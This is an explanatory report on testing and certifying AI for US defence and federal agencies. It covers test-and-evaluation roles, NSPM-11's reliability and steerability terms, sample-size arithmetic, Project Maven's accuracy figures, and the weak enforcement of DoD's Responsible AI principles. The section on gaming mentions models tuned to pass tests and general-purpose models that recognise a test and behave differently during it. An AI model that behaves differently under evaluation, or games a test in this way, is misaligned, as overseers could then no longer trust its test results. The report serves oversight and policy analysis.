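# Certifying AI for Military and Federal Use: Why Formal Standards Are Missing and What Would Make Requirements Enforceable

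## Who tests and approves AI for the US government

US defence and civilian agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that ranges from drafting letters to labelling objects in surveillance images. Contractors build some of these systems for a single mission. Others are commercial models sold to anyone, which the government wants quickly. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence department and the intelligence agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to ensure that those models are reliable and controllable. An official offered a new model therefore needs to know what it must pass before anyone uses it and who decides whether it has passed.

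No single office examines every AI system for the US government, and one system may need approvals from several people. For military systems, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) lists reviews of safety, cybersecurity, airworthiness and the ability to work with other systems. It also lists compliance with the Department of Defense (DoD) directive on autonomous weapons and the department's responsible-AI principles, and separate checks on the data and the models. Jordan and Sparrow both work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that serves the DoD. Before a system can run on a government network, a senior official must also sign an authority to operate (ATO), a decision to accept the security risk. Which of these reviews and approvals a system needs depends on the kind of system, the agency and the documents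 that bind that agency.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms are older than AI and can be explained with a bicycle helmet. A requirement states what a product must do, such as "A helmet shall protect the rider's head", and may or may not come with a test. A standard supplies the test by fixing a property, a way to measure it and the result that counts as passing. For example, a tester straps the helmet to a metal headform and drops it about two metres onto a flat steel anvil, and the headform's deceleration must stay below 300 times the acceleration of gravity. The acceptance criterion is that limit together with the number of helmets the tester must drop to be confident that it is met. A road-safety agency's leaflet advising riders to replace their helmets every five years is guidance, because riders can ignore it without breaking a rule.

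Conformity assessment means checking a product, such as a bicycle helmet, against a standard. The maker, a buyer such as a bike-hire firm, or an independent laboratory can do it. A laboratory is accredited when another body has examined its staff and equipment and formally recognised that it is competent to run drop tests. Certification is the final decision, in which an authorised body declares that this model, in this size and with this strap, meets the standard for cycling. The certificate does not cover motorcycling or next year's version with a thinner shell.

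Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, while validation checks whether it serves its purpose. An engineer verifies a helmet by weighing it and pulling on the strap to see whether both match the specification. A helmet that passes can still fail validation if it doesn't protect real riders, who do not always tighten the strap.

Defence documents use "accreditation" and "validation" more narrowly. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD Instruction 5000.98, 2024) defines accreditation as official certification that the results of a model or simulation are acceptable for their intended use. It defines validation as working out how accurately a model or simulation represents the real world. These definitions were written long before chatbots, and the "model" might be a computer simulation of a missile's flight.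 Jordan and Sparrow apply both terms, along with "verification", to the data used to train and test a machine-learning system. They treat cleaning and normalising the data as verification, and sampling and dividing it as validation. Accreditation concerns the portion that developers hold back to test the system for a particular application.

### Developmental and operational testing

DoD calls the whole process test and evaluation (T&E). Testers collect data on how a system performs, and evaluators compare the results with what the system should have done, so that somebody can decide whether to build, buy or field it. The process has two main parts.

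Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification. Contractors and the government both conduct it, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. It takes place before initial production or deployment, while engineers can still change the design, and covers components and subsystems as well as the finished product.

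Operational testing, which only the government conducts, establishes whether the system works in realistic use. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for typical military users, and the evaluation of the results. Each military department has its own operational test agency, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which reports directly to the head of the service rather than to the office buying the system. Instruction 5000.98 requires these agencies to test a version representative of what troops will receive, with trained operators and against the threats they expect to face.

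For a program that marks vehicles in aerial photographs, a developmental test might measure what share of the vehicles it finds in images the developer has never seen, and compare that share with the figure in the contract. An operational test would have ordinary analysts use the program at the pace of a real mission, with smoke, camouflage and a poor data link. A program that does well in the developmental test can still slow analysts down in the operational test.

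Aircraft have traditionally gone through developmental testing first and operational testing second. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes the process. The office managing the programme writes a master plan with thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. If the aircraft fails developmental testing, the engineers go back to the design. If it passes, it moves to operational testing, and a failure there sends it back to developmental testing. Once it passes both, it goes to an operational unit. The service declares "initial operating capability" when that unit can use the aircraft effectively, and "full operational capability" when the aircraft can perform all its intended missions, sometimes several years later.

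DoD policy also encourages integrated testing, in which the two groups of testers plan together and share data, so that operational testers can raise problems early and have less to do at the end. Weapons and combat vehicles also go through live-fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. Under *10 USC 2399*, which Congress has since renumbered, the largest weapon programmes may not go beyond low-rate initial production until their initial operational testing is complete.

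### Narrow AI and general-purpose models

The vehicle-marking program is narrow AI, which does one task. An image classifier assigns each picture a label from a fixed list. A tester can gather pictures, have people label them correctly, run the classifier and count the errors. The typical failure is also easy to describe. The National Academies give the example of a model that mislabels an object because its training data contained nothing similar.

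A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, accepts almost any request in ordinary language. The same model can summarise an intelligence report, write software and draft a contract. The buyer cannot list every use in advance, so the tester has to choose which uses to test and what counts as a good answer in each. Test results also depend on what the agency builds around the model. For testing, a model that can only answer questions is a different system from the same model with access to an agency's files and permission to send messages. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

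### Which documents bind whom

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025, drawn from five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents. These sources differ in legal force, which matters more than their titles.

A statute ranks highest and binds whomever Congress names in it, whether an agency or a private party. A regulation, which an agency issues under a statute, can also bind the public. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) requires DoD to direct the public or other agencies through regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. (DoD has also been called the Department of War since 2025, and its documents use either name.) A contract clause binds only the company that signs the contract and the agency on the other side.

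A presidential order or memorandum binds executive agencies and affects companies indirectly. In NSPM-11, the White House directs agency heads to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies, though an agency may grant a waiver of up to a year if it needs the supplier for national security. Lawyers writing on Mondaq expected the memorandum's policies to reach AI companies as contract requirements. The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, a standard provision in such documents.

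The department's own directives, instructions and manuals rank below the president's orders and bind all of DoD's components: the military services, the combatant commands, the defence agencies and the Pentagon offices. The Department of Defense's *5025 01 Change Summary*, which covers an earlier edition of the rules, explains that a directive sets out policy from the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. An instruction usually comes from the senior official responsible for a subject, who can set policy only within that subject. A manual sets out procedures. Each draws its authority from a higher source. For example, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) is a manual that rests on one directive and one instruction. DoD Manual 5000.101, on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, similarly rests on Instruction 5000.98.

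Memoranda are harder to classify because some are binding and others only give advice. A memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can bind civilian agencies, and GAO lists OMB's AI memoranda under "guidance" while counting the requirements in them. Within DoD, a directive-type memorandum binds the components until it expires, and a policy memorandum from the Secretary can set policy outside the normal system. Whether a memorandum is binding depends on who signed it, under what authority, and whether its wording is mandatory or advisory.

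Strategies and guidebooks are not binding. A strategy sets aims for the organisation that issues it, and those aims become duties only through a further document. GAO's report on weapons testing reviewed the Department of Defense's policies but not its guidance, because policies require a course of action while following guidance is generally optional. Jordan and Sparrow distinguish the documents by content, with instructions and manuals covering what testers must do and guidebooks covering how to do it. A 2023 help page from the department also excludes guides from its system of official issuances. Binding and non-binding documents often appear together, however. The *Policies and Guides Change Log*, which the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) keeps for people who buy weapons and software, lists the binding Instruction 5000.98 (December 2024) and a non-binding guidebook on developmental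 testing of AI (February 2025) with only one entry between them.

### The bodies that test, buy and oversee

Three Pentagon offices matter most for testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees operational and live-fire testing and approves major programmes' operational test plans. The President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent, and the Director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. By law, the office is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and it may advise on developmental testing but may not take responsibility for it.

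That responsibility belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is also the department's chief technology officer. The Under Secretary writes the policy on developmental testing and approves the developmental test strategies of the largest programmes under the office's oversight. The third office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), issues guidance, methods and best practices for testing AI in DoD systems and works with the other two on shared tools. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Realigns Innovation Offices* reported that a January 2026 reorganisation placed CDAO in a group of organisations led by the chief technology officer. The group also includes the Test Resource Management Center.

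On the civilian side, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), in the Executive Office of the President, tells agencies how to manage and buy AI. Its two current memoranda, both from April 2025, cover use (M-25-21) and purchasing (M-25-22). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards, and published a risk management framework for AI in 2023. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through, and must by law create a centre of expertise on AI for the whole government.

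GAO is outside the executive branch and can examine both military and civilian agencies. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI, with questions for assessors on governance, data, performance and monitoring. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them, and DoD declined one of the 13 recommendations in the weapons-testing report.

### National security systems and civilian systems

Federal law treats some computer systems as national security systems, broadly those that handle intelligence or classified information, are used to command military forces, or form part of a weapon. The category depends on what a system does rather than which department runs it, so it includes a classified network at a civilian department but normally excludes a payroll system at the Pentagon.

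National security systems follow different rules because the people responsible for them face different threats and hold different legal powers. The systems must work while an adversary is attacking them, and many details of their design and testing are secret. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) makes the Committee on National Security Systems responsible for setting their cybersecurity rules. Its four members are the chief information officers of DoD and of the intelligence community, the government-wide chief information officer at OMB, and the National Security Agency (NSA). Agencies that own or operate these systems must comply with the committee's directives. NIST's cybersecurity standards are the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The director of the NSA, as "National Manager" for these systems, can issue emergency orders and runs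 a technical centre that evaluates and certifies their security.

All of that concerns cybersecurity. NSPM-11 dealt with the separate question of how an agency may use AI on these systems by ordering further documents. It gave the committee and the director of OMB 90 days to issue a policy on the governance of AI in national security systems, as consistent with OMB's civilian memorandum M-25-21 as they judged appropriate. It also gave the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standardised methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI for national security. The President's science adviser and the National Cyber Director were to review the methods, which would then be published "where appropriate".

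## What makes a requirement testable

NSPM-11 directs the national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A tester cannot check a new model against that sentence because it does not specify what to measure, under which conditions, or what result is good enough. A requirement is testable when two competent testers working independently would run much the same test and reach the same verdict, apart from chance differences in the test cases they draw.

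### What a standard has to fix

A standard has to settle nine things. The table shows them for the program that marks vehicles in aerial photographs, with invented values.

| What the standard fixes | Example |
|---|---|
| Property | Finding military vehicles |
| Operational definition | The program has found a vehicle if its box covers at least half of it |
| Conditions of use | Daylight images from one type of drone, over desert and farmland, in clear weather |
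| Procedure | An independent tester draws images at random from recent flights that the developer has never seen |
| Metric | Share of vehicles missed |
| Threshold | Below 1% |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Configuration | One numbered version of the software, with a named camera and fixed settings |
| Expiry | After twelve months, or when the software or camera changes |

An incomplete requirement can be useless. A program that marks every object in the picture as a vehicle misses none, so a standard that limits missed vehicles would also need to limit false alarms.

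How many missed vehicles a commander should tolerate is a judgement about risk, so testers cannot work out the threshold from data. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs the system must handle. Testers would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with the authority's number to get a pass or fail. Levy and Perl reviewed the main regulatory frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework, and found none that puts a number on acceptable risk.

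The test procedure can affect whether a model meets a requirement. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a model's harm rate depends partly on how testers try to provoke harm, how they score the answers, which threats they consider and how they sample. A stricter scoring rule raises the measured rate of an unchanged model. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the form of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. If a standard doesn't specify the wording of the prompts, the same model could pass in one laboratory and fail in another.

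Small configuration changes also alter the system under evaluation. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, these include changes to how often the controller issues commands or how many past observations it uses. Rewriting a language model's standing instructions is another such change.

### The four properties in NSPM-11

Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, calls the memorandum's standard "precise" in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, but adds that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it. The definitions separate four properties that people often conflate, but some of these properties are much closer to being testable than others.

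The White House defines reliability as "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition names the property to be tested and nearly provides a metric, since a tester can count failures. A programme office can use its contract to specify what "as required" and "given conditions" mean. The definition lacks a procedure, threshold, confidence level, configuration and expiry, but engineers know how to add them. Reliability is easy to turn into a test because it concerns what the system visibly does, so a tester can repeat attempts and count how many succeed or fail. Counting takes more work for a chatbot that summarises intelligence reports, because somebody must first decide which omissions make a summary a failure.

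Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances outside the intended operating conditions. This definition names a property and implies a comparison between ordinary and unusual conditions, but it does not specify which circumstances, what level, or how large a drop is acceptable. There is no limit to the conditions outside the intended ones, so a standard has to list which to test, such as snow, smoke, camouflage nets and a damaged sensor, and set a permitted drop for each. A pass then shows robustness only to the listed conditions. Levy and Perl's own method measures a narrower kind of robustness. It estimates how often random changes of limited size to an input cause the system to give a wrong answer, and it leaves out deliberate attacks.

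Controllability means being able to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action as needed". A tester can measure both abilities in a drill by planting faults, counting how many the operators notice, and timing how long they take to stop the system. The definition doesn't specify who the operators are, which outcomes they must monitor, how quickly they must act, or how to determine when correction is "needed". The result depends on the operators as much as on the software, so the tested configuration has to include the number of operators and their training. Even a good drill covers only the faults the tester thought to plant.

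That leaves steerability, "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" towards a given set of objectives. An agency could specify the objectives here too, but "internal behavior" has no agreed operational definition. It could mean the numbers that a neural network computes between receiving an input and producing an output, or the dispositions that a developer trains into a model. Nguyen glosses steerability as "steerable to the commander's intent", which sounds more like following instructions, something a tester could check from the outside.

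Researchers who work on the first meaning often add a "steering vector", a set of numbers that pushes the network's internal state towards some concept, and see whether the output changes as intended. Their results do not yield one score per model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes success that varies with the method, the behaviour and the task. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), researchers collected 1.4 million steered outputs across 150 concepts and trained a classifier to predict from the model's early internal states whether steering would work. It scored about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering gets worse as the objective becomes more specific, which is discouraging for anyone with detailed rules of engagement, although the experiments covered single exchanges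 and no safety-critical uses. (The title uses "controllable" for what NSPM-11 would call steerable, so even the vocabulary is unsettled.)

Measuring a model's internals also requires access that a commercial vendor may not give. An agency could instead test whether the model's outputs follow stated objectives. That would be a sensible test, but passing it would not establish that the model has the property the memorandum defines.

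A presidential memorandum does not have to contain test procedures, and NSPM-11 left those to DoD and the intelligence agencies. But until a procedure and a threshold exist, an agency could argue that design documents alone show a system was "designed to be" all four things.

### How many trials a pass takes

Suppose an agency wants 95% confidence that its vehicle-marking program misses fewer than 1% of vehicles. Each trial is one vehicle, which the program either finds or misses. "95% confidence" means that a program whose true miss rate is 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a passing program is good enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how many bad programs vendors submit.

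A program that misses exactly 1% of vehicles finds any given one with probability 0.99. If the trials are independent, it finds n in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. The tester needs the smallest n for which that probability is no more than 0.05:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So the program must find 299 vehicles out of 299. If the standard permits one miss, the tester must add the probability of exactly one miss to the probability of none, and the condition becomes 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05. The smallest n that satisfies it is 473.

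The 299-trial test is cheap to run but often rejects software that meets the requirement. A program that misses only 0.5% of vehicles, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of passing. One that misses 0.1% passes 74% of the time, and the 473-trial test raises that to 92%. If the agency does not want to reject good software, it therefore has a reason to pay for the longer test.

A test plan has to set the number of trials and the number of misses allowed before testing starts. A tester who plans 299 trials, sees one miss and extends the test to 473 gives the program a second chance to pass, and a program with a true miss rate of 1% then passes about 7.6% of the time. Sequential tests avoid this problem by adjusting for checks of the results during testing. *Physical AI* describes one for robots that needs up to 32% fewer trials with the same control of error. *CORE-RL* (2026) recommends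 adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible, because the number required grows rapidly when the observed failure rate is close to the limit.

Small tests are weak evidence of reliability, even when the system never fails. With no failures in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n. *Physical AI* gives the exact bound as 13.9% after 20 perfect trials and 5.8% after 50, so 20 successes in a row are compatible with a system that fails one time in eight.

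Stricter limits require many more trials. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure. For a limit of one failure in a billion, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) puts the number at about three billion runs, and suggests proving mathematically that most inputs cannot cause a failure and sampling only the rest. That works for some conventional software, but Levy and Perl note that exact proofs become impractical for neural networks with more than a few thousand neurons, and current language models are far larger.

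Kaur audited eight collections of safety tests for AI models and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Using better testers may help more than adding tests. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a team of attackers can break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten. One failed attack by that team is as informative as about 4,400 standard prompts used to tell a harm rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. A real standard would need measured success rates, presumably obtained by trying the team on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

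### What the calculation assumes

The number 299 holds only if the trials are independent, the conditions are representative and the model stays the same. The tester must also score each trial correctly, which is easier when the model identifies a vehicle in a photograph than when it writes a paragraph of analysis.

Trials are not independent when they share a cause. Suppose the tester's 300 photographs come from 30 passes of the drone, with ten nearly identical frames from each. If the program succeeds or fails on all ten together, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 9.5%. *Physical AI* warns that a shared set-up, a shared operator or continuous running can link robot trials in this way. Tests of chatbots run the same risk when somebody fills a few templates with different names.

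Unrepresentative test conditions can do more damage, and extra trials do not fix the problem. If the program misses 0.5% of vehicles in clear weather and 20% in snow, a test in clear weather will suggest it is comfortably within the limit. If one vehicle in ten is in snow, the true miss rate is 2.45%. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports on a US Air Force algorithm whose real success rate was closer to 25%. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, its developers had trained it on sensor data from one vantage point and then used it on data from another.

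*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling how often each situation will occur in operation and drawing test cases at random from that model. Organisations' existing test cases often do not follow such a distribution. War adds a difficulty absent from road traffic, because an enemy who learns that the program struggles with camouflage nets will use more of them, which changes how often they occur.

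Once the model changes, the results of the 299 trials apply to a version no longer in use. Frontier models change every few months, according to War on the Rocks, so a certificate for one may soon be out of date. Retesting might take minutes if it only requires running 2,995 stored images through the new software, but repeating a few hundred field trials with aircraft and crews could take a season.

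### Maven: a measurement with no pass mark

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone footage automatically. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines imagery with other data to suggest targets to soldiers. The best-known figures on its accuracy date from 2024. York (2024), in *NYT: Project Maven AI Having Mixed Results*, cites Bloomberg's report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84% and 60% for "objects" rather than tanks, and adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

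These numbers come from tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. They do not show whether Maven passed, because neither account mentions a score that it had to reach, and the human figure is only a comparison. Maven would have failed a requirement to be at least as accurate as an analyst, but 60% might have been plenty if the requirement was to draw analysts' attention to places worth checking, provided that the analysts kept looking for themselves. Both accounts also omit the number of images, the software version, and the split between missed objects and false alarms. A gap of 24 percentage points is probably too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, but if the test used only a few dozen images, the true gap could be much narrower or wider.

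The lack of fixed requirements was deliberate. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the corps developed the system in 90-day cycles of building, testing and feedback, working towards goals instead of "hard-and-fast requirements". By Probasco's account, this went well. A targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000. Soldiers also switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped.

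In effect, the users' judgement took the place of an acceptance criterion. This was necessary at the start. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, notes that special operators in Somalia were already using the software when more than half of its early detections were wrong. It is less clear whether users can still do this job. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that adding large language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, and that the speed is eroding people's ability to cross-check.

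The metric may also have been the wrong one. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his arm. The survivor said that they were labourers on their way home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. The detection would count as a success on a test of object identification, because there was a vehicle. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, and a score for recognising tanks could not have provided that evidence.

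The 2024 figures predate Maven's use of language models. War on the Rocks reports that no newer test data are public and that DoD has no independent way to measure whether the gap with human analysts has closed.

### A readiness framework with the numbers left out

Maven had results but no criterion, whereas a proposed AI readiness framework has a criterion but no results. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) aims to improve on Technology Readiness Levels, the nine-step scale that DoD uses to judge how mature a technology is. Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, who heads a department at the National Intelligence University, argue that an AI system can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

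One framework for narrow AI in combat systems has five criteria. Alignment means that the system's behaviour matches its commanders' intentions and rules. Justified confidence means that test evidence supports trusting the system. Governance covers oversight and accountability, data readiness covers the quality and range of the data, and human readiness covers the training of the system's users. A system must meet "the minimum acceptable standard" in each before full deployment.

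Browne and Bailey do not set that minimum. They acknowledge this for alignment, asking what counts as "aligned enough" and saying that the framework would probably define thresholds. The other criteria also lack minimums. They say that a system that hallucinates 10% of the time is not ready and that its developers must reduce the rate to an "acceptable level", but they do not define that level. One milestone they suggest for human readiness is that "X% of operators" have qualified on the system, with no value given for X.

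Some of the criteria would be easy to make testable. An agency could replace the X with 90 and specify the qualifying exercise. Part of alignment could also be made testable. Browne and Bailey give the example of a loitering munition, a drone that circles before it attacks, which must respect no-strike zones. A standard could require 2,995 simulated missions, drawn at random from a stated set of scenarios, with no attack inside a no-strike zone. Passing would support a claim of fewer than one violation per 1,000 such missions. This test would not cover their full definition of alignment, which extends to "complex or novel situations", because testers cannot randomly sample situations that nobody has thought of.

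The framework is still a good list of subjects for a standard, and its suggestion that developers rerun their tests automatically whenever a model changes is sound. But two programme offices could apply the framework honestly to the same drone and disagree about whether the drone was ready.

### Gaming and stale thresholds

Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven in its early years, said, "You don't buy AI like you buy ammunition." Many people who build military software share that distrust of fixed specifications, and they have a point. A vendor that knows the test can tune its product to it, so Kaur requires that a pass be evidence of a real safety property and not of "having learned to pass". Thresholds also become outdated. A miss rate that was impressive in 2024 may be poor today, and a vendor that has met the threshold has little reason to improve on it.

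A testable requirement doesn't need fixed test questions. The property being tested and the required confidence level can stay the same while an independent tester draws new images for every test and keeps them secret. The pass mark can change according to a rule, such as requiring the program to do at least as well as trained analysts on the same images. A pass mark also doesn't have to slow development. Maven's managers had already hired a company to test continuously and had tied each 90-day cycle to military exercises, so they could have set a pass mark for every cycle without freezing the software.

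Hidden test sets need their own rules, especially about repeat attempts. If a vendor submits twelve versions in a year and each misses exactly 1% of vehicles, each version has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test, and the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. To hold the yearly chance to 5%, the tester would have to require 546 trials without a miss from each version. The tester should also release as little as possible about the results, since detailed scores help a vendor work out what is in the set.

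Fresh test images are scarce for some of the most important targets. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* notes that it is much easier to photograph pedestrians and streetlights from many angles than Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. Developers use artificial images to make up for the shortage, and testers who do the same have to show that success on those images predicts success on real ones. Keeping a test secret is also less effective with a general-purpose model that can recognise an unfamiliar test as a test and behave differently during it.

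## What makes a requirement enforceable

Suppose the vehicle-marking program misses three vehicles in the 299-image test. It has clearly failed. The programme office might then send the software back to the vendor, or it might field it anyway and promise to look into the misses. The rules around the test, rather than the standard itself, determine which of these the office may do.

### Five questions

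Five questions are enough to judge those rules: whom the requirement binds, whether it says "must" or "should", who checks compliance, who may waive it, and what happens if it isn't met.

When a requirement doesn't say who must meet it, people can easily agree with it and leave the work to someone else. "AI should be accurate" has this problem. "The contractor shall deliver software that passes the test" avoids it by making one company responsible. Representative Don Bacon said at a May 2025 hearing that DoD often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

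Officials treat "must" and "should" differently. OMB has stated that agencies should use an online repository, developed by GSA, to share what they learn from buying AI. Officials at four agencies, including DoD and GSA itself, told GAO that they were not prepared to do so because their own policies did not require them to collect such lessons.

Whoever checks compliance needs access to the evidence and, ideally, no stake in the result. A vendor that scores its own program has the evidence but also an interest in passing. An independent laboratory avoids that conflict, but it may not be able to see the evidence if the vendor keeps its model secret.

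A requirement can allow waivers and still be strong if a named official has to sign each one, give a reason and set an end date, so that others can see how often waivers are granted. NSPM-11's supplier waivers, for example, last at most a year. A wartime commander may have good reason to want a program that misses 2% of vehicles when the alternative is no program. If nobody can waive the requirement, officials under pressure will probably reinterpret it instead, without leaving a record.

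The consequence of failure can simply be that the system does not advance, without any further punishment. For example, the law keeps a large weapon programme in low-rate production until its initial operational testing is complete. For a contractor, the consequence might be a withheld payment. Without any consequence, good answers to the other four questions only ensure that the failure is well documented.

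### Testable and enforceable are different things

A requirement can have a clear test without legal consequences for failing it, or the reverse. The requirement for bicycle helmets has both. The drop test gives a clear result, federal rules forbid companies to sell helmets in the United States that fail it, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls and fines.

If a DoD guidebook recommended the 299-image test, with no misses allowed, the recommendation would be testable. But a programme office could skip the test, or fail it and field the software anyway. The recommendation would still have some value, because an office that ran the test would know its software's weaknesses.

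The opposite case is a binding term that no one knows how to measure. DefenseScoop reports that a Pentagon memo gave acquisition leaders guidance on supporting the President's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" when they buy AI. If a contracting officer writes "ideologically neutral" into a contract, the government can act against a vendor that breaches the term. But two competent testers could easily disagree about whether a chatbot is neutral. A vendor therefore cannot find out in advance whether its product complies, and whoever interprets the term has a lot of power.

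Some requirements are neither testable nor enforceable. In 2020, DoD adopted the principle that its personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI. No measure of appropriate care exists, and the principle sets no penalty for exercising too little.

### From five principles to 64 lines of effort

That principle was the first of five, and DoD has spent the years since trying to put them into practice through an effort it calls Responsible AI. GAO describes the effort as DoD's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, also meant to speed up their adoption.

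The Department of Defense's (DoD) ethical principles for AI came from the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel, after 15 months of consultation. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2020 DoD press release, gives their text. DoD is to exercise judgement and care, and take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. The relevant staff must understand how a system was built and how it works. Each system must have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested for those uses throughout its life. Engineers must design systems so that people can switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.

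The principles are worded firmly ("will", never "should"), but they bind "DoD personnel" and "the Department" without making any particular person or office responsible. The release made the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, CDAO's predecessor, the focal point for coordinating the work, which is different from checking compliance. It mentioned no waivers and no consequences for violations. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) criticized the first principle as open to many interpretations.

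That complaint is fair for the first principle but less so for the last two. An auditor could ask a programme office for its list of defined uses and the test records for each, and a tester could try the off switch. Better definitions would help with the rest. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, proposes keeping "responsible" and "traceable" as DoD's own terms and adapting the other three to NIST's vocabulary. For example, "governable" would become "safe". Shared terms would make tests easier to write but would not oblige anyone to run them.

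The Department of Defense (2021) went further with a memorandum that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed in May 2021. It reaffirmed the principles, applied them to all of DoD's AI "of any scale", and added six "foundational tenets":

- governance, meaning structures for oversight and accountability
- warfighter trust, through training and a testing framework that includes real-time monitoring
- tools and policies that cover an AI product from design through purchase to use
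- requirements validation, which means writing Responsible AI into "all applicable AI requirements"
- cooperation with allies, industry and universities
- a workforce trained in Responsible AI

Hicks addressed the memorandum to senior Pentagon leaders, the combatant commanders and the directors of defence agencies, but the subject of the sentence that introduces the tenets is "the Department", not any of these officials. The Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was to "develop, assess, and report on" implementation, so the same official would build the programme and evaluate it. A new Responsible AI Working Council included representatives of the Inspector General and DOT&E, which both check other offices' work, but the council's job was to give input and coordinate. The memorandum has no procedure for waivers and no penalties.

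The memorandum does contain some clear requirements that can be checked by date. Offices had 14 days to name their representatives on the council, and the council had 150 days to deliver a final implementation plan. The 150 days ran out on 23 October 2021, and DoD's published plan is dated 2022. An internal version may have been ready on time, but if it wasn't, the memorandum attached no consequence to the delay.

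Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's later review, told NPR that the document containing the tenets is a memo, "so it's not a department instruction", and that DoD has signalled it "should be implemented" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The memo's text uses "will", but it had come to be treated as a "should". An instruction would have been harder to treat that way. If DoD reissued the six tenets word for word as an instruction, it would settle their legal status but would not help testers, because the text contains no test.

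The plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, broke the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to particular offices, which makes it the most specific of the three documents about who has to act. CDAO provides guidance and policy, while the components carry out their assigned efforts and find the money and people themselves. CDAO also checks progress, at least by recording which efforts are complete.

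Completing the list would not certify anything, though. According to GAO, the efforts include developing the tools, processes and resources people need to apply the principles. One of the first efforts components completed was appointing their own Responsible AI leads. A component can finish work like this before any of its AI systems has passed a test.

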